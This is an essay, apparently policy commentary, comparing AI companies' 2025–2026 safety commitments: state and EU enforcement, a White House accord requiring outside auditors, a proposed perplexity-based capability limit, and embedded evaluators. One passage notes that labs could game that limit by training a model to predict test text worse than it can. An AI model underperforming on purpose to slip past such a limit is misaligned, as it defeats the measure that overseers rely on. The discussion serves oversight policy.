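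This gives companies a reason to put less in their frameworks. The law requires them to describe thresholds but sets no minimum, so a lawyer might advise calling every number an example, as Meta does with many of its pass marks. I think state enforcement is still worth that loss, because a modest promise the state can enforce is more useful than an ambitious, unenforceable one. State enforcement may not last, however. Duball notes that Congress has tried before to override state AI rules and has not agreed on national ones.

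### The European code

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Companies that don't sign must show compliance some other way.

For the most capable models, signatories agree to write a safety framework covering four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, report to the EU's AI Office and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators.

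Meta refused to sign that month. Its head of global affairs said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company would probably sign, and it did, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Microsoft's signature may explain why it added the last two of those risks to its 2026 framework. But Meta has since written more detailed rules on loss of control without signing anything, so a signature is a poor guide to the quality of a company's plan.

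The EU's AI Act carries a larger penalty. It lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with enforcement starting in August 2026. At Meta's recent rate of advertising revenue, 3 percent would be about $7 billion. The Commission can fine Meta for breaking the Act, but not for declining to sign the code of practice.

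### One sentence from each company

In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "rigorous about mitigating these risks". A court would almost certainly call this puffery, since it names no risk and no action. The letter predates California's law, but Meta could probably repeat the sentence today without being held liable. The attorney general would have to prove it materially false, and Meta could respond with more than a hundred pages of test results. An auditor couldn't check the statement, because "rigorous" sets no standard to compare Meta's work with.

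The letter's claim that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves is factual in nature, and Zuckerberg repeated it to investors. The claim could have caused Meta legal trouble if it had no such systems, but Meta could point to its Facebook agents. The statement most open to challenge was therefore the one about what Meta's AI could do, as the safety promise was too vague to challenge.

Suleyman was bolder when he wrote that humanist superintelligence "can't open a Pandora's Box", but the sentence carried little legal risk in November 2025. A court might dismiss the image as rhetoric. It would also read the whole essay, which is more cautious elsewhere, and note that Microsoft had no such system to sell.

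The statement that a model "can't" cause a catastrophe would carry more legal weight if Microsoft made it about a finished model. Suppose the company's own staff had rated that model high risk for biological weapons, and its safeguards had failed in testing. The statement would then be a claim about catastrophic risk that the company's own records contradicted. The attorney general could ask who had seen the results, and the good-faith exception would be hard to use if Suleyman had seen them.

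### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the title doesn't mean the accord is about systems far beyond human ability. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent outside auditor assess them, and create a board committee to consider the auditors' reports.

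Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that the idea for the pledge came out of a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The pledge's board committee resembles the arrangement in his August essay. Microsoft did not sign, though Satya Nadella attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text.

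Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no penalties and, at first, no dates.

The deadlines came on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, names the same six companies, again without Microsoft. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

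If the companies name their auditors, outsiders should be able to check within weeks whether they met the first deadline. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, receive no report for two years and still have met its deadline.

Oddly, the companies also hire their auditors a month before they are required to have standards to audit, and they write those standards themselves. An auditor can still usefully check whether staff follow the rules and whether managers act on warnings. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who had seen those concerns in time might have made them harder to ignore.

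Microsoft signed a code backed by law, which Meta refused to sign, but stayed out of the voluntary accord that Meta wrote. This suggests that Microsoft has accepted the stricter outside check. But Suleyman said in December 2025 that developers should accept more audits, and Microsoft could hire an auditor by the same deadline without signing anything.

### A limit on capability, and evaluators with a desk

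On 30 November 2026, OpenAI executives Altman and Brockman suggested a commitment that people could measure. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The two added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

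Their suggested measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model reading a passage gives the words that actually come next probabilities of p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A developer can calculate it during training, so a limit could take effect before anyone had built a dangerous system.

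Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it any better at predicting the next word, so a company at the limit could keep improving its models that way. A company might also game the measure simply by training a model to predict the test passages slightly worse than it could.

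Kaplan works for a competitor, but publishing his own company's numbers makes his criticism more credible. The proposal also deserves credit for being specific enough that a rival could find particular faults in it within four days, which nobody could do with a vague term like "rigorous".

In July the Future of Life Institute complained that the companies had called for a pause without defining what would trigger it, what would lift it or who would decide. Altman and Brockman have now proposed answers to the first two questions. An agreement would still have to settle who decides, and none exists.

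In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

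Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, while METR can only publish what it finds. Still, Anthropic kept this promise within about a month, and the result was visible.

| Question | Accord deadlines | Altman and Brockman's limits | Kaplan's reply | METR at Anthropic |
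|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Six named companies | Laboratories that agree to the limits | Anthropic, for its own figures | Anthropic and six METR staff |
| What do they do? | Form teams, hire auditors, set standards | Stay below a limit until safeguards are adequate | Publish figures and offer to collaborate | Give access and allow publication |
| What triggers it? | Two dates | Reaching the limit | Nothing further | Nothing has to: access has begun |
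| How do they measure it? | By whether each step has happened; each company sets its own standards | Perplexity, as a suggestion | Disputes perplexity as a measure | By the evaluators' own judgement |
| Who checks? | An auditor the company hires, and a board committee | Left to a future agreement | Anyone can read the figures | METR |
| What follows if they do not do it? | No penalty | Left to a future agreement | Nothing | METR can report it publicly |

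A single company could combine these pieces without waiting for the others. OpenAI could write a capability limit into its published framework, using a better measure if Kaplan is right, and name METR to judge whether its safeguards are good enough to exceed it. If OpenAI exceeded the limit before METR judged the safeguards good enough, METR could say so, and California could fine the company for breaking its own framework. Meta and Microsoft could make the same commitment.
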